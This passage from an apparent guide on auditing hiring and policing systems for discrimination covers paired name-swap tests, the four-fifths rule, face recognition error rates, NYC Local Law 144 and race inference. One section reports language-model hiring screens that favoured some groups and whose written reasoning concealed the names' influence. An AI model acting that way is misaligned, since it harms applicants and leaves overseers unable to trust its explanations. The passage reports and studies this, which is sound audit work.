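where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 40 pairs. Chance would produce such a split about one time in 60, so the employer has good evidence that the names matter. The pairing is what makes the test so sensitive. If the 168 and the 152 had come from two separate samples of 400 people, chance would produce a gap of at least that size about one time in four.

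The hiring screen could fail this test even though it meets equalised odds, because equal error rates don't show how many people from B would have passed under other names.

Language models can give different answers to the same text, so the employer should also submit some applications twice, unchanged. If 6% of those pairs disagreed, the model's usual inconsistency would account for about 24 of the 40 changes. That inconsistency favours neither group, so it would not explain why 16 more people did better under group A names than under the other group's names. An even split of 20 to 20 would not prove that names are harmless, because group A names might help applicants for one kind of job and hurt applicants for another.

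### What a name also signals

A name can suggest a person's age, religion, country of birth or social class, as well as their race or sex. In the United States, some distinctively Black names are more common among families with less education, so an employer who rejects applicants with these names may be reacting to their apparent class, their race or both.

To separate the effect of group from the effect of class, an auditor needs several names for each group that suggest different classes. Suppose group B names common in less educated families do four points worse than group A names common in more educated families. If group A names common in less educated families do three points worse than that same baseline, most of the gap comes from class. The distinction matters legally. Sargeant and Magnusson note that income and poverty are not protected attributes in the UK, so a lender that refused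 people for owning a cheap type of phone would not break discrimination law by that alone. But if the penalty for apparent poverty fell mostly on one ethnic group, it could still be indirect discrimination.

Changing only the name can also produce an unlikely résumé, such as one with a man's name and a degree from a women's college. The model may then respond to the mismatch instead of the applicant's sex. If the auditor changes the college as well, she may also change how prestigious the degree looks.

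### When an auditor cannot rerun the system

Rejected applicants and regulators often have only a record of past decisions. They can use it for situation testing, which Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang describe in *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning*. For a rejected applicant from group B, the auditor finds the most similar applicants in each group and compares their selection rates. To judge similarity, she uses only the features that directly affect the decision and gives more weight to those with larger effects. She counts the rejection as discriminatory if the gap between the rates exceeds a limit, typically five percentage points. That limit is too strict for small comparisons, because with 20 people from each group, one extra selection moves a rate by five points.

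For systems that rank people, Ferrara proposes a method called CONDOR. It removes the parts of the ranking and the protected attribute that the recorded features can explain, then tests whether what remains of the two is related. If it is, people from one group tend to rank lower than people from the other with the same recorded features. The method can't be used to check whether those features are themselves fair, and the effect of a legitimate but unrecorded qualification may look like bias.

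Ferrara also proposes a test for systems whose biases cancel out. The auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each person's score, using a standard technique called Shapley values. She then trains a second model to predict people's groups from these contributions alone. If it does better than chance, the features contribute differently to the groups' scores, even if the groups' selection rates are equal. But this test is much broader than the legal one. If people in group A have more work experience, experience will contribute more to their scores, and the second model will do better than chance even though the system applies one rule to everyone. A positive result therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't establish direct discrimination.

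### Splitting a gap by its causes

The paired test found that names accounted for four points, but the gap between the groups is 12. A causal analysis tries to explain the rest. In 2018 the computer scientists Zhang and Bareinboim published a formula that divides such a gap into three parts:

- The direct part comes from the system's response to group membership itself.
- The indirect part comes from things that group membership affects, such as schooling.
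- The spurious part comes from background differences that accompany group membership but are not caused by it.

Let *Q* stand for an applicant's qualifications, and let *D*(A, *Q*(B)) be the decision she would receive if the screen saw a member of group A with the qualifications she has as a member of B. The 42% in the paired test is an estimate of how often people from B would be selected in that case. Suppose a causal model predicts that 47% of them would be selected if belonging to A had also given them better schooling. The gap then divides as follows:

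| Part | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | P(*D*(A, *Q*(B)) = 1 \| *G* = B) − P(*D* = 1 \| *G* = B) | 42% − 38% = 4 points |
| Indirect | P(*D*(A, *Q*(A)) = 1 \| *G* = B) − P(*D*(A, *Q*(B)) = 1 \| *G* = B) | 47% − 42% = 5 points |
| Spurious | P(*D* = 1 \| *G* = A) − P(*D*(A, *Q*(A)) = 1 \| *G* = B) | 50% − 47% = 3 points |

The middle terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the whole gap. The direct part resembles direct discrimination, but the other eight points could still amount to unlawful disparate impact.

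An experiment can establish the direct part, because the auditor controls the screen's inputs. The 47% figure depends on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The auditor has to draw the arrows from outside knowledge and assume she hasn't left out an important common cause, such as parents' income.

The choice of causal graph can change how a gap is classified. Suppose the spurious three points arise because more people from group B live in a region with few training colleges. If they live there by historical accident, the graph has no arrow from group to region. If they live there because landlords elsewhere refused to house them, the graph has that arrow, and the three points become indirect. The employer's records would look the same in either case.

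### Is race a single switch?

All these counterfactual methods imagine a person whose race or sex is different. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?*, argue that causal graphs misrepresent what such a change would mean. A graph treats sex as one trait, with arrows leading to others such as a person's choice of degree, and assumes that any one arrow could be changed without changing the rest. But they argue that being a woman in a given society partly consists of the roles, expectations and treatment that come with it. If so, some of the arrows connect a category with part of what makes it up, rather than a cause with its effect, much as having three sides is part of being a triangle.

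This problem arises in practice in name-swap audits. An auditor who replaces a female applicant's name with a man's must decide whether to change her netball team, career break and women's network too, and the data can't determine the answer. Leaving these details unchanged tests only the effect of the name, while changing them assumes that they are part of being a woman and not separate facts about this applicant.

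According to Weerts and colleagues, defenders reply that counterfactual analysis at least forces auditors to state exactly which difference they think caused the worse treatment. Courts also routinely compare claimants with hypothetical people. The objection is strongest against the indirect part of a decomposition, which requires predicting how someone's whole life would have gone if their race or sex had been different. A paired test is much less vulnerable because its result holds on any account of what race and sex are. The system selected 28 people under one name and rejected them under another. It is still unclear how much that result reveals about the system's treatment of the group.

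### Audits of language models used in hiring

Early audits of language models gave mixed results. In 2023, separate studies led by Tamkin and Veldanda found that telling a model not to discriminate largely removed race and gender bias. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used about 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions to test an older kind of model, which ranks résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. The models significantly favoured white names in 85% of tests and women's names in 11%. *JobFair*, another 2024 audit, found bias against men.

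In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the reassuring results from 2023 would hold under realistic conditions. They varied the names on 111 real résumés from information technology workers to suggest Black or white men or women. Each model decided whether to interview the candidate, and every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

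The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the open model Mistral Small rose from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6% to 9% when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering removed these gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gap was 12%.

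Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks thought Meta's statements about diversity might be the cause, but removing them made little difference. British and American law also protect white and male applicants from direct discrimination, so the direction of the bias doesn't make it lawful.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the names changed, but never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning. An employer who checks for direct discrimination by reading a model's explanations could therefore miss it.

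In another test, the models still favoured candidates who appeared to be Black when the résumés had no names. The résumés instead mentioned an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university nearby (Georgetown or Emory). Differences in the colleges' prestige could also explain the gap, but it shrank greatly when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using unrelated text. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race.

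### Why the audits disagree

Later audits haven't settled the direction of the bias:

| Audit | What differed between candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan (2024) | Names | Usually favoured white names, seldom women's |
| *JobFair* (2024) | Gender | Against men |
| An and colleagues (2025) | Names | For women, against Black men, by 1 to 2 points |
| Karvonen and Marks (2025) | Names or colleges | For Black and female candidates, by up to 12 points |
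| Tan and colleagues (2026) | Languages, activities and hobbies | Tended to favour Chinese and Caucasian men |
| Chen and Xiao (2026) | Community work and interests | Under 0.13 points on a 100-point scale |
| *PopResume* (2026) | Protected attribute, in a causal model | Direct effect in 49 of 80 cases |

The audits disagree partly because they measured different things. A difference of 0.13 points in a score changes the outcome only for candidates very close to the cutoff. Asking for only the top 10% puts many more candidates near the cutoff, which may be why the gaps returned when Karvonen and Marks did this in their tests.

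The models also differ. Wilson and Caliskan tested models that only compare texts, while the chatbots in later audits had further training, often including training to avoid prejudice. That training may have overcorrected in some cases, but no audit in the table establishes that it did. The signals and groups also vary. In Tan and colleagues' résumés, for example, a language may suggest a useful skill as well as an ethnicity.

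Karvonen and Marks' results suggest that the prompt matters at least as much as any of these. Adding a company's name to the prompt took the same model, with the same résumés and the same instruction against bias, from almost no gap to a large one. An employer therefore can't rely on a published audit to learn whether its own tool discriminates. It has to test the tool with its own prompt, job descriptions and cutoff, and test again whenever any of them changes. Even Karvonen and Marks' realistic prompts mostly lacked a detailed job description, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

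### When treating groups alike is the wrong answer

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model is sometimes correct to change its answer when the group in the question changes. A paired test treats every such change as a sign of bias. American law, for example, requires men but not women to register for the military draft, so a model that gives both the same advice about registering is wrong about one of them. In the paper's example of a moral difference, calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one.

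The researchers wrote eight sets of questions, about 16,000 in total. Some sets depend on facts, such as what the law says, and others on values. A good answer distinguishes between the groups in half the questions and treats them alike in the other half. The researchers measured how often a model draws a distinction when it should, and how often the distinctions it draws are justified. A model that always treats groups alike would never draw an unjustified distinction, but it would fail the half of the questions that require a distinction.

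Across ten models, Wang and colleagues found that common ways of reducing bias could backfire, because a model trained to disregard group differences also disregards the relevant ones. An auditor can guard against this by deciding before a paired test which answers should differ between groups. Hiring will have few such cases, but one is a job at a women's refuge for which the law allows the employer to require a woman. The questions about values are harder, because people disagree about when a difference between groups should matter, and a model's score partly measures whether its answers match the views of whoever wrote the questions.

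## How is disparate impact measured?

To measure disparate impact, an auditor counts the outcomes for everyone who applied, group by group, rather than examining one application at a time as in a paired test. The arithmetic is simple, and most disputes are about what to count.

### Choosing what to count

The auditor first picks a practice, such as the employer's résumé screen, and the stage at which to count. Suppose the screen passes 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 380 of 1,000 from group B. The employer interviews everyone who passes, then hires 40 from A and 38 from B. The selection rates are 50% and 38% at the screen, but 4% and 3.8% for the whole process. In the *Uniform Guidelines*, the EEOC (1978) and three other federal agencies said they would normally examine the whole process first, and its separate steps only if the whole process showed a disparity. But workers can also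 challenge a single step in court, as the Connecticut promotion exam case established, so the employer should count both after the screen and after hiring.

The auditor next chooses the pool of comparison, which is usually everyone who applied. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines tell employers to leave out people who withdraw. Applicant figures can miss a disparity that arises earlier, for example if a job advert puts off most people in group B. Sometimes the right pool is the local population, and then its boundaries matter. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of firefighters in Brooklyn, where an auditor could compare women's share of the jobs with their share of the population of either Brooklyn or all of New York City. Some claims have failed because the claimants chose too broad a population.

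The auditor also has to choose which groups to compare. Under the guidelines, she compares men with women, and each racial or ethnic group with the one that has the highest selection rate. She can normally skip groups that make up less than 2% of both the local labour force and the applicants.

### The four-fifths rule

The EEOC sets out the calculation in four steps, which give these results for the hiring screen:

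1. Divide the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied. The selection rates are 50% for A and 38% for B, a difference of 12 percentage points.
2. Find the group with the highest rate, here A.
3. Divide each group's rate by the highest rate. The impact ratio for B is 38/50, or 0.76.
4. Check whether any ratio is below four fifths, or 0.8. B's ratio is, so the screen fails.

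The method is the same with more than two groups. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian rate is below the four-fifths threshold.

The agencies adopted the rule to direct their attention to serious gaps, and wrote that it was "not intended as a legal definition". A gap below the rule's threshold can still count as disparate impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a special recruiting drive has produced an unusual pool of applicants. If an employer keeps no records, the agencies may infer a disparity from the missing data when its workforce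 contains too few members of the group.

One exception to the four-fifths rule concerns practices that exclude few people. Suppose an employer rejects applicants with arrest records, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, which passes the 0.8 cutoff. But Hispanic applicants are 2.5 times as likely to be disqualified, and the EEOC says it would treat this as an adverse impact. The result can also depend on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. The hiring screen selects 50% of A and 38% of B, a ratio of 0.76, which is below the cutoff. It rejects 50% of A and 62% of B, a ratio of 0.81, which is just above it.

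### Could the gap be due to chance?

The impact ratio measures the size of a gap but not how easily chance could have produced it. For that, an auditor with a large sample can use the two-proportion z test:

*z* = (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*<sub>A</sub> + 1/*n*<sub>B</sub>)]

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the selection rates, *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. The bottom of the fraction is the typical size of a gap expected by chance. In the hiring example it is 2.2 points, so *z* is 12/2.2, or about 5.4. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5% of the time if the system treated the groups alike.

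The table compares the hiring screen with one at a much smaller employer and one at a much larger employer. The last two columns show the range of long-run ratios compatible with the data (a 95% confidence interval) and the smallest true gap the test would detect four times out of five.

| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | *z* | Plausible range of the ratio | Smallest gap reliably detected |
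|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 1.2 | 0.48 to 1.19 | 28 points |
| 1,000 | 50% and 38% | 0.76 | 5.4 | 0.69 to 0.84 | 6 points |
| 10,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 2.8 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 2 points |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule with a gap that could easily be due to chance, while the large employer passes with a gap that is very probably real. If the large employer had selected group B at group A's rate, it would have selected 200 more people from B. Even for the original screen, the long-run ratio is almost certainly below 1, but there is some doubt about whether it is below 0.8.

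The z test is unreliable for very small samples, so auditors use Fisher's exact test instead. It holds the group sizes and the total number selected fixed, and calculates how often random selection would give a result at least as uneven. The EEOC describes an employer that picks three of 20 men and one of ten women, a selection rate ratio of 0.67. If the employer chose four of the 30 at random, it would pick at most one woman 59% of the time. One woman is the most likely result, so the low ratio is no evidence of a disparity. For the employer with 50 applicants per group, Fisher's test gives a 31% probability that random selection would produce a gap of at least 12 points in either direction.

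The EEOC preferred a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, because significance tests often miss real disparities in small samples. If an employer's long-run hiring rates were 50% for one group and 38% for another, a z test on 50 applicants per group would detect the gap less than a quarter of the time. But the four-fifths rule can flag a disparity that doesn't exist. With the same number of applicants and a long-run rate of 44% for both groups, chance alone would push the ratio below 0.8 about three times in ten. The best remedy for a small employer is to combine several years of hiring for the same job, which the guidelines also suggest. An employer of any size should report the ratio with its plausible range, because the size of a gap doesn't show how certain it is.

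### A screening aid mistaken for the law

Watkins and colleagues argue that computer scientists wrongly treat the four-fifths rule as the legal test for disparate impact. Failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find unlawful disparate impact. Courts give more weight to significance tests, and an employer can still try to justify a practice that produces a statistical gap. The rule's proper use is outside court, where regulators with few staff need a quick way to decide which employers to investigate.

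Researchers nevertheless called the ratio itself "disparate impact", and software spread this usage. Watkins and colleagues reviewed seven fairness tools in 2022 and found that six suggested a threshold of 80%. Fairlearn was the exception, but they found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold there, found none and used the 80% from another toolkit. Aequitas applied the same limits to other measures, such as false positive rates, a use the agencies did not intend in 1978. Some definitions also compared groups with the majority group instead of the group with the highest rate, which would miss a disparity if a minority were selected most often.

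Lending and health care have no four-fifths rule of their own. A developer who adjusts a model until its ratio reaches 0.81 meets a convention for sorting cases but may still lose in court if the remaining gap is significant and unjustified.

### How pooling misleads

An auditor can also get the wrong answer by adding together decisions that different people made about different jobs or courses. The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed two years later. The six largest departments together admitted 45% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, an impact ratio of 0.68. Department by department, the picture is different:

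| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four departments and a slightly lower one in two. Their overall rate was lower than men's because most of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

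Pooling can also hide a disparity. Suppose an employer selects 80% of group A's applicants and 60% of group B's for warehouse jobs, and 40% of A's and 20% of B's for office jobs. Each group has 1,000 applicants. In group A, 800 apply for office jobs and the rest for warehouse jobs, while in group B, 800 apply for warehouse jobs and the rest for office jobs. The employer then selects 52% of B's applicants overall and 48% of A's, even though B has the lower selection rate for both jobs.

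Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a measure for this problem in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). They begin with demographic disparity, which exists when a group makes up a larger share of the people rejected than of the people accepted. At Berkeley, women were 46% of those rejected and 32% of those admitted, a disparity of 14 points. Conditional demographic disparity repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the department they applied to. A common way to summarise the results is an average weighted by the number of people in each category:

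CDD = (*n*<sub>1</sub>DD<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>DD<sub>2</sub> + …) / *n*

DD<sub>1</sub> is the disparity in the first category, *n*<sub>1</sub> is the number of people in it, and *n* is the total. For Berkeley the result is about −2 points, a slight disparity in women's favour. Since positive and negative disparities can cancel in the average, the auditor should also check each category's disparity.

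Wachter and colleagues designed the measure as evidence for European judges, who decide case by case which comparisons are fair. They don't claim it can settle whether a disparity is unlawful, because someone still has to justify the condition. At Berkeley, for example, comparing admission rates within departments is a fair test of the admissions committees but a poor test of the university, which also decides how many places each department gets.

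### Combined groups and rankings

The EEOC does not require employers to compare combined groups, such as Black women with white men. It reasons that a neutral procedure with no disparate impact on any race or sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. But a procedure can have a disparate impact on a subgroup alone, as the earlier example of suited men from group B showed.

Because combined groups are often small, Ferrara proposes a standard significance test for the large ones and Bayesian estimates for the rest, and identifies groups too small to support a useful conclusion. Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. Seven racial categories and two sexes make 14 combined groups and 91 possible pairs, so an auditor who tested every pair at the 5% level would expect four or five false alarms even if the system treated all groups equally. Using the highest rate as the benchmark makes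 this worse, because a very small group may have the highest rate by chance.

Rankings raise a different problem, since a system that only puts people in order has no selection rate until someone draws a line. The calibrated scores from the hiring example show how much the line matters:

| Lowest score accepted | Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50% | 22% | 0.44 |
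| 0.4 | 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 100% | 60% | 0.60 |

The auditor should therefore calculate the ratio at the cutoffs recruiters use. If they have no cutoff and read from the top until they tire, she can weight each position by how much attention it gets. A common weight for position *k* is 1/log<sub>2</sub>(*k* + 1), which gives the first candidate 1 and the tenth 0.29. In a list of ten with five people from each group, group B gets 80% as much attention as group A if the two alternate with A first, but only 54% if A fills the top five places.

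### Error rates in police face recognition

When a system's mistakes can harm people, the auditor also needs to compare error rates. This requires knowing the right answers, which a laboratory test can provide for face recognition. In December 2025 the British government published tests of the software that police use to search photographs of people taken into custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), officers run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million images.

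The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images, balanced by sex and across three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. The software gives each possible match a similarity score and returns only the matches that score above a threshold.

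| Person in the photograph | False matches, threshold 0.8 | Correct matches, threshold 0.8 | Correct matches, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

The false match rate is the share of searches that returned somebody when the right person was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, the software found nearly everyone it should have in every group, but its false matches fell overwhelmingly on Asian people and Black women. The figure for Black people as a whole hides a wide difference between women and men. The rate for white people is so low that its margin of error is just as large. The exact ratio between groups is therefore unreliable, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

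Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches, but the software then missed more of the people it should have found. It missed 13% of Black people and 2% of Asian people. The four-fifths rule would be a bad guide here because this disparity passes it, with a ratio of 0.89 between the correct match rates for Black and Asian people.

The two kinds of error also affect different people. A false match harms someone in the database who resembles the person in the photograph, because they may become a suspect. The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigator must both check any match, which reduces the risk, but the laboratory did not test how well they do this checking.

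The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. With only 401 volunteers, that standard is easy to meet. At a threshold of 0.85, the software returned false matches for 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for white people, and the laboratory judged that this difference was not significant. A gap of that size could still matter over thousands of real searches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance" for the replacement software, and the same caution applies to that finding.

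Measuring the disparity didn't ensure that anyone corrected it. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of it only about a year later and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces had meanwhile complained that a measure against the bias produced fewer potential suspects, and had persuaded officials to reverse it. The government has asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias affected anyone.

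### New York City's Local Law 144

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor must calculate the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The law requires this ratio by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined, which is more than the federal guidelines require.

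For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. In the hiring example, the median score is 0.2, and 50% of A and 38% of B score higher, so the published ratio would be 0.76. An employer that interviewed only people who scored 0.8 would publish the same figure, although its true ratio would be 0.44.

The law doesn't cover age or disability. It doesn't require auditors to check error rates, statistical significance or whether the tool predicts who will do good work, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that number, though anyone suing under other laws could use it as evidence. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole factor in the decision, is given more weight than any other factor, or overrides human conclusions. Employers decide for themselves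 whether their tool meets any of these conditions.

Few employers seem to have decided that the law covers their tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit might not use such a tool or might think its tool is exempt.

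The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the enforcement agency. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17 possible violations among the same companies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints. Candidates are also unlikely to complain about a tool no one has told them about. The agency accepted most of the audit's 13 recommendations. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they will deter few employers unless the agency looks for violations itself.

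### Mobley v. Workday

The largest American case about AI hiring tools involves many of the same measurement problems. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the collective age claim that the court provisionally allowed in May 2025. In June 2026 the judge allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

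The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions and there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. It also says the case concerns three separate features, built by two companies on different data, that each customer switches on and configures for itself. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a hearing on the age collective is due on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins that motion, the applicants would have to pursue their age claims individually.

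Workday's argument is partly about what counts as the practice and partly about pooling applicants for different jobs. The proposed classes cover thousands of job openings at hundreds of employers over six years. A single selection rate for everyone over 40 could mislead as badly as Berkeley's totals did, either by hiding a disparity or by suggesting one that doesn't exist. The plaintiffs could avoid this by comparing older and younger applicants for the same job, with the same feature switched on, and then combining the results. A single applicant could hardly make that comparison, because she would see only her own rejections. Even a large class would need to know applicants' age, race or disability, which employers' records often omit.

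## How can disparate impact be measured when race or religion is not recorded?

An auditor needs to know which group each applicant belongs to in order to calculate an impact ratio, but many organisations don't have that information. The auditor can infer it from names and addresses, ask people directly, or have someone else who holds the data do the counting.

### Why the information is missing

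The law sometimes restricts asking people about their race or religion. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that American lenders generally may not require applicants for credit cards or car loans to state their race, yet must show that they don't discriminate by race. Mortgage lenders do record race, so researchers often use mortgage data to test methods of inferring it. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places special restrictions on the use of data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not on data about age or sex.

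Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) report in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that American health insurers don't know the race of most of their members, partly because collecting it is expensive and partly because people fear discrimination if they answer. Other organisations, such as the US tax authority, don't ask for race at all.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

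The main American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname with figures on the share of each race that lives in a given area.

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The analyst calculates the right-hand side for each race, then divides each result by the total of all the results so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

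Suppose that 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B, and that one in 1,000 members of A and four in 1,000 members of B live in her neighbourhood. Multiplying the two proportions for each group gives 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 for A and 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016 for B. Dividing each product by their total, 0.0022, gives a 27% probability that she belongs to A and a 73% probability that she belongs to B, although A was more likely based on her surname alone.

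The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to address. Broad categories break this assumption. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Asian", which covers people of Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese descent, among others. An Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

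The census data are also incomplete. The surname table covers only names that appear at least 100 times, and *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the table omits many minority surnames and that the census often undercounts minorities. McCartan and colleagues still consider BISG's probabilities generally accurate. But even perfect probabilities can lead to a wrong estimate of the disparity between groups.

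### How inferred race distorts a gap

The simplest approach assigns each person to their most likely group and then compares outcomes between groups. Chen and colleagues use a hypothetical lender to show how this can go wrong. The lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one with the same population. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, so its true approval rate is 70%, compared with 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who knows only people's addresses and assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group would measure a gap of 100 points.

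The alternative is to weight people by probability, so that each resident of the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a member of the advantaged group and 0.3 of a member of the other. This gives the correct gap of 40 points, but only because the lender treats neighbours of different races alike.

The hiring example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose that 1,000 applicants live in a northern district, where 70% belong to group A, and 1,000 in a southern district, where 70% belong to group B. The 12-point gap in selection rates could arise in either of these ways:

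| How the screen selects | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap weighted by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% of the north and 29% of the south, whatever the group | 12 points | 30 points | 12 points |
| 50% of group A and 38% of group B in both districts | 12 points | 4.8 points | 1.9 points |

In the second case, each district's overall selection rate combines the two groups' rates, so both methods miss most of the difference between the groups. The weighted figures give an impact ratio of 0.96 instead of the true 0.76, so the employer would wrongly conclude that the screen easily passes the four-fifths rule.

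Chen and colleagues inferred race from location alone in about 17 million mortgage applications that also recorded the applicant's stated race. Assigning each applicant to a single group exaggerated the racial gaps in approval, while weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each group understated them. Requiring a higher probability before assigning a group made the exaggeration worse, and a 90% threshold excluded 63% of applicants.

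These errors matter outside research. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, and critics later found evidence that the method overstated disparities. Assigning people to their most likely group is still common. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Meta did this with a 50% threshold in the system that checks who sees its ads. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that inferred race can also distort audits that adjust for other factors, even when most individual labels appear correct.

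### Corrections and bounds

McCartan and colleagues' correction, called BIRDiE, relies on a different assumption: among people of the same race in the same area, surname is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose that applicants in one district whose surnames indicate a 90% chance of belonging to B pass the screen 39.2% of the time, and those whose surnames indicate a 10% chance pass 48.8% of the time. If *a* and *b* are the two groups' selection rates, then

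0.1*a* + 0.9*b* = 39.2%

0.9*a* + 0.1*b* = 48.8%

The only solution is *a* = 50% and *b* = 38%, the true rates. BIRDiE applies the same idea to many surnames at once. McCartan and colleagues tested it on voters in North Carolina, where the electoral roll records race. The true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. Weighting by probability gave an estimate of 24.1 points, and BIRDiE gave 48.5.

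BIRDiE's assumption fails if the decision-maker reacts to names. In the hiring example's paired test, changing names alone moved the selection rate by four points, so BIRDiE would be unreliable there. An auditor should run a paired test before trusting this correction.

Kallus and colleagues avoid such assumptions by calculating every gap consistent with the data. In the second row of the table, the employer would see that 464 applicants from the north and 416 from the south passed. Between 164 and 464 of the northerners who passed could belong to group A. With the range for the south calculated in the same way, the true gap could be anything from 65 points in A's favour to 55 points in B's favour.

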